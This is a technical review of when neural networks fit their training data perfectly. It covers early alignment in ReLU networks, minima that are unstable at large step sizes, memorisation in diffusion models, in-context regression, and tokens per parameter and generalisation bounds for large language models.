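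Other papers study how small the error eventually becomes. *Approximation results for Gradient Descent trained Shallow Neural Networks in 1d* (2022) measures the error over a continuous range of inputs, which makes every finite network under-parameterised, and proves an accuracy guarantee for networks trained by gradient flow. *Approximation Results for Gradient Descent trained Neural Networks* (2023) extends the guarantee to deeper networks, but assumes without proof a condition on the kernel. The guaranteed error also falls more slowly with network size than the error of older methods such as splines. *Approximation and Gradient Descent Training with Neural Networks* (2024) replaces gradient flow with ordinary gradient descent.

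### Where the theorem stops

Both of Bowman and Montúfar's theorems about new inputs describe only the early part of training, up to a stopping time. The bound on the kernel's drift grows in proportion to time, so for any fixed width it eventually becomes too weak to be useful. The theorems therefore don't identify the solution that an under-parameterised network finally reaches.

They also assume an activation with a bounded second derivative, such as tanh or softplus, which excludes ReLU because of its kink at zero. The smooth function ln(1 + e^(αx))/α approximates ReLU, with a sharper bend as α increases. In the first paper's proof, the required width then grows like α⁴, so a bend ten times as sharp requires 10,000 times as many neurons.

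The proofs assume noiseless targets, with yᵢ = f\*(xᵢ) for every example. Noise would have components along all the eigenfunctions. The behaviour of least squares suggests that the network would fit the components with small eigenvalues late, as happened in the MNIST experiment, but the theorems don't establish this.

The most serious restriction is that the kernel must stay close to its starting value. A network that learns new features changes its kernel, along with the kernel's eigenfunctions and eigenvalues. In their second paper, Bowman and Montúfar cite compelling evidence that the kernel adapts to the target later in training, and they say their framework does not cover this.

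### When the kernel changes

Kalvankar's thesis examines this case experimentally on the circle, with ReLU networks of 128 to 1,024 neurons, the narrowest of which has 512 parameters. These networks also count as under-parameterised because the theory averages the loss over the whole circle, although a computer has to replace the circle with a finite grid.

The thesis first considers kernels frozen at their starting values. On any fixed set of low frequencies, the difference from the ideal kernel shrinks like 1/√m, so quadrupling the number of neurons, m, halves it. Replacing the circle with n random points adds another difference, which shrinks like 1/√n. With 4,096 points, the components at first decayed at almost exactly the predicted rates, and differences appeared only once the remaining errors were small.

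The networks then learned a target that combined a constant with waves of frequencies 1 to 6. For each width, Kalvankar compared ordinary training with training under the frozen kernel.

| Width | Lower final loss |
|---|---|
| 128 | Changing kernel |
| 256 | Changing kernel |
| 512 | Changing kernel, by a smaller margin |
| 1,024 | Frozen kernel |

The changing kernel did better because it grew much stronger on the constant and on frequency 1, which speeds up the learning of those components. The effect was largest in the narrowest network, where the kernel also moved furthest from its starting value. The improvement did not come from matching the sine waves more closely, and for several higher frequencies the match became worse.

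The original target had its largest amplitudes at low frequencies, which might have caused the effect. Kalvankar therefore repeated the experiment with two other targets, one with equal amplitudes and one with its largest amplitudes at high frequencies. The kernel still grew stronger on the low frequencies, and the increase was larger than with the original target. In these small networks, the change in the kernel reinforced the usual tendency to learn low frequencies first.

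That order is not strict. In preliminary runs with one hidden layer, two hidden layers or an attention block, the wave of frequency 1 always shrank first, but the others sometimes overtook one another. In the attention block, frequency 4 eventually decayed further than the rest. All of this evidence comes from simple targets on a circle. Kalvankar describes a theory of the changing kernel as the main open problem.

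Such a theory would also have practical uses, because a preference for smooth functions can be a drawback. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent Toward the Rich Learning Regime* (2026) notes that this preference can be useful regularisation in some tasks, but hinders work on scientific and engineering problems that depend on fine detail. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) argues that analyses of a fixed kernel offer little guidance on how to redesign a finite network to weaken the bias. It studies finite-width networks directly but keeps their features fixed, so it too leaves out how feature learning affects the order of learning.

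## Networks that could fit every example but do not

In the earlier examples, training missed an available perfect fit because of inactive neurons or specially built targets, and widening the network usually fixed this. Boursier and Flammarion prove that, with enough noisy data, gradient flow can stop short of a perfect fit no matter how wide the network is, and that the imperfect fit predicts new data better than a perfect one would. They call the number of examples beyond which this happens the optimisation threshold.

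They distinguish this case from the under-parameterised one, which their text defines as n much larger than m (one figure caption mistakenly reverses the inequality). In their setting the network has ample parameters, but the path that training takes keeps it from fitting every example.

### Neurons that turn before they grow

The network has one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons, one output and no biases, and all its weights start very small. As in the earlier argument about rescaled networks, a neuron's input weights w change at the rate aD and its output weight a at the rate w·D, where the vector D is the sum of (y − f(x))x/n over the examples on which the neuron is active. At the start the output f(x) is almost zero, so each term is close to yx/n and the neurons hardly affect one another.

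The direction of w turns at a speed that depends on the ratio of a to |w|, which stays the same if all the weights are scaled down together. The length of w grows roughly exponentially, so if a and |w| are about equal, weights that start a thousand times smaller need an extra 6.9/|D| units of time to reach a given size. With small enough starting weights, most neurons therefore finish turning while the network's output is still close to zero. During this phase, called early alignment, neurons with positive output weights turn towards D, and those with negative output weights turn away from it.

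D depends on which examples the neuron is active on, so different neurons can settle in different directions. For n perpendicular inputs there are about 2ⁿ possible final directions. With many examples in few dimensions, however, D is close to its expected value for every direction of w at once. Boursier and Flammarion prove that the largest deviation from the expected value is of order √(d log n / n) for data of a fixed size. The factor d log n comes from Cover's result that a neuron can have at most about nᵈ different sets of active examples.

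If the rule behind the data is linear and the inputs x and −x are equally likely, the expected D is the same for every neuron. Suppose the inputs are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the target is the first coordinate. The products yx are then (1, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, −1). A neuron is normally active on exactly one input from each opposite pair, so D is (2, 0)/4 = (0.5, 0) whichever two inputs activate it. All neurons with positive output weights turn towards (1, 0), and all others turn towards (−1, 0).

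### Why training stops at least squares

Let β be the weights of the true linear rule. After alignment, the neurons with positive output weights are active on exactly those examples where β·x is positive, and the rest are active on the other examples. On its half of the data, each group computes a single linear function, whose weights are the sum of aw over the group. The group grows until this function is the least-squares fit to its half. D is then zero for every neuron in the group, and training stops at a local minimum. The final network computes

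f(x) = σ(β₊·x) − σ(−β₋·x)

where β₊ and β₋ are the two least-squares solutions. If they were equal, this would be exactly the linear function β₊·x. With finite data they differ slightly, so the fitted function has a slight bend.

The Jacobian J shows why the spare parameters don't help. For an active neuron, the derivatives of the output with respect to w and a are ax and w·x, both linear in x. The rows of J for each half of the data therefore span at most d dimensions, so J has rank at most 2d. With five-dimensional inputs, JJᵀ has rank at most 10 at the end of training, even with a million neurons and thousands of examples.

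The theorem requires n to be at least of order d³ log d. Inputs very close to the boundary β·x = 0 could fall on the wrong side of an imperfectly aligned neuron, so the theorem assumes a gap around the boundary of relative size 1/√d. Because the inputs have length about √d, the deviation in D is of order √(d² log n / n), which is smaller than the gap once n reaches this order. The result then holds for any width, with a failure probability of order d²/n + 2⁻ᵐ.

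Even without early stopping or a penalty on the weights, the expected error exceeds the noise by only about d/n, as in ordinary least squares. A perfect fit would typically leave an excess error that persists as the number of examples grows, as in tempered overfitting.

Two neurons are enough to represent the final function. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves that gradient descent can train a network of two ReLU neurons to learn a linear rule from a finite dataset. Both neurons quickly align with the rule's direction, as in the wide network. The two-neuron network has 2(d + 1) parameters, so it is under-parameterised when n exceeds this number. Early alignment can therefore lead to much the same function on either side of p = n.

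### Ten thousand neurons and five inputs

Boursier and Flammarion tested the prediction on a network with five inputs, 10,000 neurons and 60,000 parameters. The targets followed a linear rule with added noise of variance 0.09. For each training set size, they ran stochastic gradient descent for eight million steps, by which time training seemed to have settled.

They place the optimisation threshold near 3,000 examples, where the network still has 20 parameters per constraint. In the table, a neuron counts as aligned if it lies within about 26 degrees of the least-squares solution or its opposite (a cosine above 0.9 or below −0.9).

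| Training examples | Training loss | Test loss | Aligned neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Near zero | Far above that of least squares | 31% |
| 5,000 | Slightly below the noise variance | Slightly above that of least squares | 91% |

The experiment dropped two of the theorem's most artificial assumptions. The inputs were ordinary Gaussian vectors, with no gap around the boundary, and the starting weights did not satisfy the theorem's condition that each output weight be at least twice as large as the length of its neuron's input weight vector. As a result, a few neurons did not align and later grew to fit individual examples. With 8,000 examples, the training loss was about 0.082, compared with about 0.090 for least squares, because these neurons had fitted some of the noise. This had little effect on the test loss.

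With ten inputs, perfect fits stopped at around 10,000 examples, and the network came close to least squares only at around 80,000. Doubling the dimension from 5 to 10 multiplies d³ log d by about 11. In the experiments, it raised the number of examples at which perfect fits stopped by a factor of about five, from roughly 2,000, and the number at which the network came close to least squares by about 27. Boursier and Flammarion see rough agreement with d³ in the point where perfect fits stopped, but two dimensions are too few to establish a power law.

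A linear rule is an easy case, so they also generated targets with a network of five ReLU neurons. The trained networks again stopped fitting the data perfectly at around 2,000 examples, but the training and test losses did not both come close to the noise variance until around 17,000.

### When large steps rule out a perfect fit

A rival explanation concerns the size of the training steps. Near a minimum, a step of size η multiplies the distance from it by 1 − ηλ in a direction where the loss has curvature λ. In the earlier case with one weight and three examples, the factor was 1 − 14η. A step size of 0.15 makes it −1.1, so each step overshoots and ends further from the minimum. Gradient descent can stay near a minimum only if the curvature is at most 2/η in every direction.

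Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, apply this condition to networks with a single input and one hidden layer. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces. Let S be the sum of the absolute changes in slope where the pieces meet, with less weight on changes near the ends of the data. At a perfect fit, the largest curvature of the loss is at least 1 + 2S, so a stable perfect fit must satisfy

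S ≤ 1/η − 1/2

Fitting noise requires a large S. Suppose 30 inputs are evenly spaced over an interval of length 1 and the noise alternates between +0.5 and −0.5 around a true value of zero. The line joining the points alternates between slopes of +29 and −29, so its slope changes by 58 at each interior point. With Qiao and colleagues' weights, S is about 27, and no step larger than about 0.04 is stable. With 300 inputs, this limit on the step size falls to about 0.0003.

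For random noise around a zero target, Qiao and colleagues prove that gradient descent cannot settle at a perfect fit unless the step size is at most of order 1/n². This condition doesn't depend on the network's width, because S depends only on the function, not on how many neurons produce it.

Their experiment used 30 noisy examples of a tent-shaped function and a network of 100 neurons, which has 301 parameters. The network learned a simple function with few bends at a step size of 0.4, but began to fit the noise at 0.01. At large step sizes, the bends of many neurons had moved outside the range of the data, where they no longer affected the shape of the fit.

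They also show that stable solutions generalise. Away from the ends of the data, the gap between training error and expected error vanishes as n grows. If training also brings the loss below that of the true function, the squared error relative to the true function is at most of order n^(−4/5), up to logarithmic factors. Methods with a fixed kernel can't do better than n^(−2/3) in the worst case. But they don't prove that gradient descent reaches such a solution, and their guarantees cover only one input dimension.

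### Separating the two explanations

| | Early alignment | Unstable minima |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | Can be infinitely small | Must be larger than order 1/n² |
| Starting weights | Very small | Any |
| Data in the main theorem | Linear rule, n at least of order d³ log d | One input, noisy targets |
| What the theorem establishes | Where training ends | Where training cannot settle |

The clearest test is to reduce the step size. If instability alone kept the network from fitting the noise, small enough steps should let it do so. Boursier and Flammarion took the network trained on 8,000 examples and trained it for four million more steps, reducing the step size from 0.01 to about 10⁻⁸. The training loss fell only from about 0.082 to just above 0.0815. They report that training from scratch with a step size of 0.001 again ended near least squares.

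The restart is weaker evidence than one might expect from four million steps. Its step sizes add up to about 3,300, compared with 80,000 in the original run, so it covered only about 4% as much time under gradient flow. It shows that the loss does not fall quickly once the steps are small, but it doesn't rule out a very slow escape. The theorem is better evidence for its own setting, because gradient flow has no finite steps that could make a minimum unstable.

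In Qiao and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the network fit the noise when trained with smaller steps. Its starting weights were ordinary-sized, so there was less reason to expect early alignment. Each explanation is therefore well supported in its own setting, and both could apply to the same network. Boursier and Flammarion say it is still unclear which, if either, explains similar behaviour in larger models.

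### Where wide networks do reach zero loss

These results are consistent with the convergence proofs for wide networks, which assume larger starting weights. With larger weights, each neuron barely moves during training, so the neurons keep their varied directions. Boursier and Flammarion accept that their network should fit perfectly if it starts with large weights, but say that showing this for large n would take an impractical number of parameters.

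Small starting weights don't always prevent a perfect fit either. On the perpendicular inputs that Town and colleagues study, training pauses at a series of saddle points, where a new neuron starts to grow each time, and very probably still reaches zero loss. In that setting n is at most d, so many directions are available to the neurons. An earlier paper by Boursier and Flammarion, *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (2024), treated losing directions as a drawback because it can prevent a perfect fit. Losing them helps when n is much larger than d and the targets are noisy.

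The argument also depends on ReLU. With a smooth activation, the neurons of an infinitely wide network continue to cover all directions, so the infinite-width proofs described earlier imply a perfect fit if training converges. But real widths may be far from this limit. When Boursier and Flammarion replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth activation common in language models, a network of 10,000 neurons failed to fit 500 examples. They suggest this is because GELU is almost linear near zero, and the small starting weights place every neuron there. Using Adam instead of stochastic gradient descent made little difference.

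Poor minima can persist at any width even when the targets contain no noise. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) constructs a target network of three ReLU neurons with two inputs. For every student network with at least three neurons trained to match it, the loss has a local minimum that is not global. Replacing one neuron in the three-neuron student's minimum with several that point in the same direction and split its weight gives a local minimum for a wider student.

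Such minima can exist even if training rarely reaches them. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) simulated gradient flow from 1,000 random starting points at each of three widths. Student networks as wide as the target often became trapped, with some neurons pointing away from the target's neurons and the others compensating. Adding one or two neurons destabilised these minima. Extra width can therefore help training escape some poor solutions, although it does not prevent early alignment.

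### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. Its network learns to do this from training images with noise added, usually with squared error as the loss. The loss can't reach zero, because different images can produce the same noisy one. The denoiser with the lowest possible loss on a given training set outputs a weighted average of the training images, with most weight on those closest to the noisy input. This denoiser is the counterpart of a perfect fit, and a model that used it would memorise the training set, generating only copies of those images.

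In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained pairs of networks on separate sets of face photographs. They then had each network generate an image from the same noise.

| Photographs in each set | Generated images |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near copies of training photographs |
| 1,000 | Similar to a training photograph, with distortions |
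| 100,000 | New faces, nearly identical for the two networks |

With 100,000 photographs, the error was also the same on training and test images at every noise level. The agreement between the two networks is stronger evidence of generalisation than the equal errors, because it shows that the result hardly depends on which photographs each network was trained on. Yoon, Choi and colleagues conclude from their own experiments in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize* that memorisation and generalisation are mutually exclusive in these models.

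One explanation is limited capacity. According to *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023), Yoon and colleagues hypothesise that models generalise when the dataset is large and the network comparatively narrow. Ye et al. (2026), in *Provable Separations Between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, prove that a network must grow with the number of training examples to represent the memorising solution, while a more compact network can represent the true solution. If capacity were the only obstacle to memorisation, the networks that do not memorise would be under-parameterised.

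Other work suggests that memorisation depends on training time. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) reports that even heavily over-parameterised diffusion models generalise before they begin to memorise. This paper and *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) independently found that the time until memorisation begins grows in proportion to the number of training examples. If a model trained on 2,000 images began to copy them after one day, the same model trained on 100,000 images would begin to copy them after 50 days.

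Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, tested this on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10, with networks of 3 million to 201 million parameters. The networks did memorise when trained for longer, and the time before memorisation began was again proportional to the number of images. Larger networks began to memorise sooner but produced better images before they did. Marion and Wu conclude that practical models avoid memorisation mainly because training stops first. If so, the networks trained on 100,000 faces may have gone on to memorise them with more training, and the comparison with Boursier and Flammarion's local minimum is weaker than it first appears.

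The same experiments show that the parameter count is a poor guide to memorisation. Each image has 3,072 numbers, so one noisy version of each of 2,048 images imposes about 6.3 million constraints. Training keeps adding fresh noise, and after 15 versions of each image the constraints outnumber the standard network's 93 million parameters. That network still learned to copy its training images, since near copies don't require it to meet every constraint exactly. *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*, by George, Veiga and Macris, finds that the number of noisy versions per image affects whether a model memorises.

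*Taking a Big Step* (2025) extends the stability argument to diffusion models. In its small examples, the learned function approached the memorising solution as the steps became smaller. In Marion and Wu's larger experiments, bigger steps improved the images and delayed memorisation relative to the total distance the steps could cover. These benefits appeared during training, whereas the stability argument covers only where training can settle.

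### Regression from examples in a prompt

A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied a simple version of this ability in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, on prompts containing up to 16 examples of a noisy linear rule with eight inputs. Each prompt's rule came from a fixed pool, but the inputs and the noise were always new.

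Two strategies are possible. The first compares the examples with every rule in the pool and averages the rules, giving most weight to those that fit best. It gives the lowest possible training loss but works badly for rules outside the pool. The second is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. It ignores the pool and is the best strategy for new rules drawn from the same normal distribution. The first strategy is the counterpart of interpolation, although the noise keeps its loss above zero.

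With up to about 64 rules in the pool, the transformer followed the first strategy. With more rules, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then increased the number of prompts per rule, which one would expect to favour learning the pool. The increase had this effect up to a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Above that, more training brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, even though solutions with a lower training loss exist.

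Lack of storage is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The main transformer had eight layers of width 128, or about 1.6 million weights by the usual formula, while 32,768 rules of eight numbers each contain about 262,000 numbers. Making this transformer wider did not raise the threshold. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, and making it wider or deeper did raise the threshold, so capacity matters up to a point. A penalty on large weights lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse.

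Raventós and colleagues checked whether the smaller transformer had been trained too briefly, as seems to happen with diffusion models. Well below the threshold, it first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it to learn the pool. The time before this shift grew roughly as the square root of the number of rules. Above the threshold no shift occurred, even when they trained for two million steps instead of 500,000, and the threshold stayed where it was. This is better evidence of a lasting preference than the diffusion experiments provide. But the runs were finite and the step size shrank towards the end, so a much later shift remains possible.

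## Where large language models fall

Given a sequence of tokens, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, raises the probability of the token that follows in the training text. Those who argue that current models are under-parameterised count each prediction as one example, so they compare the number of training tokens, n, with the number of parameters, p. They conclude that theories of interpolation describe hardly any network in practical use, and that classical statistics is enough to explain how these models generalise.

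The ratio of training tokens to parameters has risen steeply. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. In its 2022 work on the Chinchilla model, DeepMind studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more data. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, put the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter at every scale. Developers have since used much higher ratios, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, mention a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. In the same year, Varma and Hassibi still called deep learning "typically highly overparameterized".

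Many leading laboratories publish neither number, but some developers of open models publish both. DeepSeek (2026) gives them for the Pro and Flash versions of V4, and a later DeepSeek (2026) report covers V4.1-Flash. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) and the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describe two more models. All five are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer holds many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A model's active parameters are those that process a given token.

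| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 1,875 |
| A.X K1 | 519 billion | 10 trillion | 19 | 300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 21 | 670 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 17 trillion | 43 | 1,300 |
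| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748 billion | 45 trillion | 60 | 2,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,500 |

The total for V4.1-Flash includes 196 billion parameters in a lookup memory, and its training tokens include images. Every model in the table was trained on more tokens than it has parameters, whichever parameters we count.

### What a token demands of the model

A language model has one output for each token in its vocabulary, so Q is about 50,000 for GPT-3. Under squared error, GPT-3's training text would impose Qn constraints, or about 86,000 per parameter. But language models are trained with the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. This loss is close to zero as long as the correct token's score exceeds all the others by a wide margin. A network can therefore satisfy more of these conditions than it has parameters,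 as in other kinds of classification.

Many tokens also constrain the model little or not at all. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial redundancy in training collections. A second copy of a web page adds no new constraint, and a token that any competent model would predict adds a very weak one.

The loss on fresh text also has a floor above zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. If one word follows a given passage three times in four and another word follows it otherwise, even the best prediction has an expected loss of 0.56 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

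This floor doesn't rule out interpolation, because it limits the training loss only where the same passage occurs more than once in the training set with different continuations. Long passages are almost always unique, so a model with enough capacity could memorise what follows each of them.

### How much a model can memorise

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorise, in bits. They trained small GPT-type transformers on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, because 2¹¹ = 2,048, so a sequence carries 704 bits. Random tokens follow no rule, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The amount memorised is the information in the dataset minus the bits needed to encode it using the model's predictions.

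As the dataset grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter. That is enough to store about 35,700 sequences, or one random token for every three parameters. The average over all the models was 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.8 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the storage raised capacity by only 9%.

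Real text is more predictable and takes up less capacity. Finzi and colleagues give about 2 nats per token, or 2.9 bits, as a typical loss. At the main estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, a model is full after about 1.25 tokens of new text per parameter. By this estimate, GPT-3's training text contained about 1.4 times as much information as the model could store. Llama 3 8B could store about 29 billion bits, and its training text contained about 43 trillion bits, or 1,500 times as much.

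The estimate assumes that the rate measured in small models holds for large ones, but the rate varies with the setting. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same method on random labels with a different family of transformers and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The ReLU classifiers described earlier fitted nearly three random binary labels per parameter, which is nearly 3 bits. Cover's result for linear classifiers amounts to 2 bits per weight.

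None of these differences would change the conclusion for recent models. To memorise 20 tokens of text per parameter, a model would have to store about 58 bits in each parameter, which usually occupies only 16 or 32 bits. All of the text could fit only if it were far more predictable than it is to current models.

Morris and colleagues also found double descent. As the dataset grew for a fixed model, test loss on both random tokens and web text peaked near the point where the information in the data matched the model's capacity, then dropped rapidly. Random tokens contain no patterns that generalise, so the best possible test loss on them is that of uniform guessing, and the excess near the peak must come from overconfident predictions. For web text, they suggest that a model without enough capacity to store examples individually has to share information between them, which leads it to generalise.

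The peak therefore lies where the amount of data, measured in bits, equals the model's capacity, not where n equals p. This happens at three parameters per token for random tokens and, by the estimate above, at about 0.8 for ordinary text. Every recent model in the table was pretrained on far more data than it would take to reach the peak.

### One pass or many

If training uses each token only once and the text is well shuffled, the loss on each new batch, measured before the update, is a test loss. Gradient descent then follows noisy estimates of the gradient of the population loss, and there is no fixed training set whose loss it could drive to zero. The network's size should therefore be compared with an unlimited supply of examples, and by that standard every finite network is under-parameterised.

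Developers increasingly repeat some of their training data because new text is running short. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the total at 20 tokens per active parameter and varied how much of the text was new. An 80-million-parameter dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, processed 1.6 billion tokens. With 512 repetitions, only about 3 million of those tokens were distinct, or about one per 26 parameters, and the training loss fell below 0.01. The loss also fell below 0.01 for a 200-million-parameter dense model at 160 repetitions, with one distinct token per eight parameters.

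A language model can come close to interpolating its text if the text is short enough. The loss on held-out text rose slightly at eight repetitions and sharply beyond 64. Ordinary training repeats text much less. Jha and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues that about four passes over the data work as well as new text. Training on 20 tokens per parameter over four passes still uses five distinct tokens per parameter, four times the estimated capacity.

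Repetition also varies within a dataset. GPT-3 made 3.4 passes over Wikipedia but less than one pass over its large web collection. When Jha and colleagues mixed repeated computer code with fresh web text, the loss on new code rose as it had without the web text. The loss on web text rose only when the repeated code made up at least half of the training tokens. A model can therefore overfit one part of its data even though it has far too few parameters to memorise the whole.

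The ratio of distinct tokens to parameters does not fully explain the harm from repetition. The harm from a given number of repetitions hardly changed when Jha and colleagues raised the total from 20 to 80 tokens per active parameter, although this quadrupled the number of distinct tokens per parameter. If the ratio alone mattered, the models should have tolerated four times as many repetitions.

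In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters matter more for overfitting than active ones, so the lower ratios in the table are the relevant ones. Mixture models with 80 million active parameters began to degrade at four repetitions, and by 32 the dense models had overtaken them. The dense model with 200 million parameters degraded about as much as mixture models with 158 million and 244 million total parameters, although those used only 80 million on each token.

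Mixture-of-experts models may overfit repeated data partly because the router settles early. A tenth of the way through training, it sent 60% of tokens to the same leading expert as at the previous checkpoint, and by the end more than 95%. Each expert therefore trains repeatedly on nearly the same small share of the text. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, reduced the overfitting so much that mixture models beat dense ones even at 64 repetitions. Dropout did not make the router less settled, so Jha and colleagues attribute the overfitting mainly to what the experts learn.

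### Fine-tuning reverses the ratio

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on much smaller datasets to adapt it to particular tasks or to following instructions. Ten thousand examples of 500 tokens each contain five million tokens. If fine-tuning changes all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model, there are 1,600 parameters for every token, so a model that was under-parameterised in pretraining is heavily over-parameterised in fine-tuning.

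The answer changes again if fine-tuning adjusts only some of the parameters. Schmidt and colleagues describe low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to selected weight matrices. A rank-8 addition to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. Adapting two such matrices in each of 32 layers gives about 4.2 million trainable parameters, slightly fewer than the five million tokens. Such methods rely on the hypothesis that adapting a trained model requires changes in only a few directions. If so, the number of parameters that could change is a poor guide to how many the task needs.

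Interpolation, where a model fits its training data perfectly, can return after pretraining, which again raises the question of which perfect fit training selects. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares two kinds of reward model, which score a language model's responses. An explicit reward model adds a linear output to the network's internal representation, while an implicit one derives its score from the probabilities the network gives to the response. In a simplified setting where training reduces to logistic regression on separable data, gradient descent brings both kinds to perfect accuracy on the training set, but the implicit one fails on tokens that did not appear in that set.

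### Whether classical statistics is enough

Even if pretraining is under-parameterised, classical theory may not describe it. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) explain in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that statisticians developed the classical theory for problems with few features and abundant data, often holding the number of features fixed as the data grew, and that modern AI systems challenge its assumptions. At a constant 20 tokens per parameter, the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so it never becomes negligible by comparison.

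In least squares with 20 examples per weight, estimating the weights adds only about σ²/19 to the expected error, or 5% of the noise variance, by the formula given earlier. That formula assumes independent examples and a unique best fit that is easy to find, but tokens in the same document depend on one another, and an under-parameterised network can have poor local minima.

Tokens within a document depend on one another, so researchers usually treat each document as one example, which raises the ratio of parameters to examples. With documents of 2,000 tokens, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter has 100 parameters per document, and Llama 3 8B has about one. Finzi and colleagues write that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Earlier researchers obtained meaningful generalisation bounds by counting documents, but only after compressing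 the model more than a hundredfold, which ruined its performance.

### A bound for compute-optimal models

Finzi and colleagues avoid the problem by bounding a narrower quantity. They keep every context in the training text fixed and ask how the loss would change if the next token were redrawn from its true distribution. Given the preceding tokens, the difference between the actual and expected loss on the next token averages zero for a model fixed in advance. Inequalities for sums of such differences don't require the tokens to be independent.

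The trained model depends on the data, so the bound has to cover every model that training might have produced. As in the calculation with 32-bit parameters, that means counting them. Finzi and colleagues round each parameter to b bits, which leaves at most 2^(bp) models. This gives a complexity per token of

C ≈ (p/n) b ln 2

With high probability, the expected loss of the rounded model, after a slight smoothing of its predictions, exceeds the original model's training loss by at most

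C ln Q + s√C + √(2C) + g

The first term is the complexity multiplied by the loss of random guessing. In the second, s measures how much the loss varies around its expected value under the model's own predictions. The third is the loss added by smoothing, which mixes in a small uniform probability so that no single token can have an unlimited loss. The last, g, is the increase in training loss caused by rounding.

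They work through a typical case with 20 tokens per parameter, 3-bit rounding and a vocabulary of 50,000, for which C is about 1/9.

| Term | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| Complexity times random-guess loss | 1.2 |
| Variation of the loss | 0.03 |
| Smoothing | 0.47 |
| Rounding | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.8 |

If the training loss is 2 nats, the bound guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8 nats, compared with 11 for random guessing. The bound is informative but loose. A loss of 3.8 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 45 equally likely tokens, while a loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing among about seven.

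More data per parameter tightens the bound. At Llama 3 8B's 1,875 tokens per parameter, with the other values unchanged, C falls to about 0.001 and the total to about 0.16 nats, most of which comes from rounding. The argument from tokens per parameter is therefore sound for this quantity. A model with many tokens per parameter can't have a large gap between its training loss and its expected loss on the same contexts.

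Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public training data. They chose checkpoints near 20 tokens per parameter and rounded their weights to 4 bits. The bound improved as the models grew, although they left out the largest model because rounding damaged it too much. The improvement came from the variation and rounding terms. The two largest terms stayed the same because they depend on p/n and b.

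A second estimate of complexity bounds the information in the trained model instead of counting its parameters. Suppose that a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes each piece of text using the current model's predictions, and both then train on that piece. By the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained model. The total number of bits sent, minus the number needed to encode the text with the finished model, is an upper bound on the information in the model. This bound equals the area between the loss curve and its final level.

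For Pythia, this area grew roughly as the square root of p, while the number of tokens grew in proportion to p. The information stored per training token therefore falls with scale even when the number of parameters per token does not. The parameter count still gives the tighter bound for models of Pythia's size, but extrapolation puts the crossover between 20 and 30 billion parameters. Finzi and colleagues say that this argument shows that the models' complexity is low but does not explain why.

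### What lowers the loss as models grow

Finzi and colleagues divide the expected loss into the unpredictability of text, the model's failure to fit what is predictable, and the gap between training and expected loss. When a model is trained with few passes over the data, the gap is usually tiny compared with the other two. Larger models must then improve mainly by fitting better, which is not addressed by theories about which of many perfect fits a network learns.

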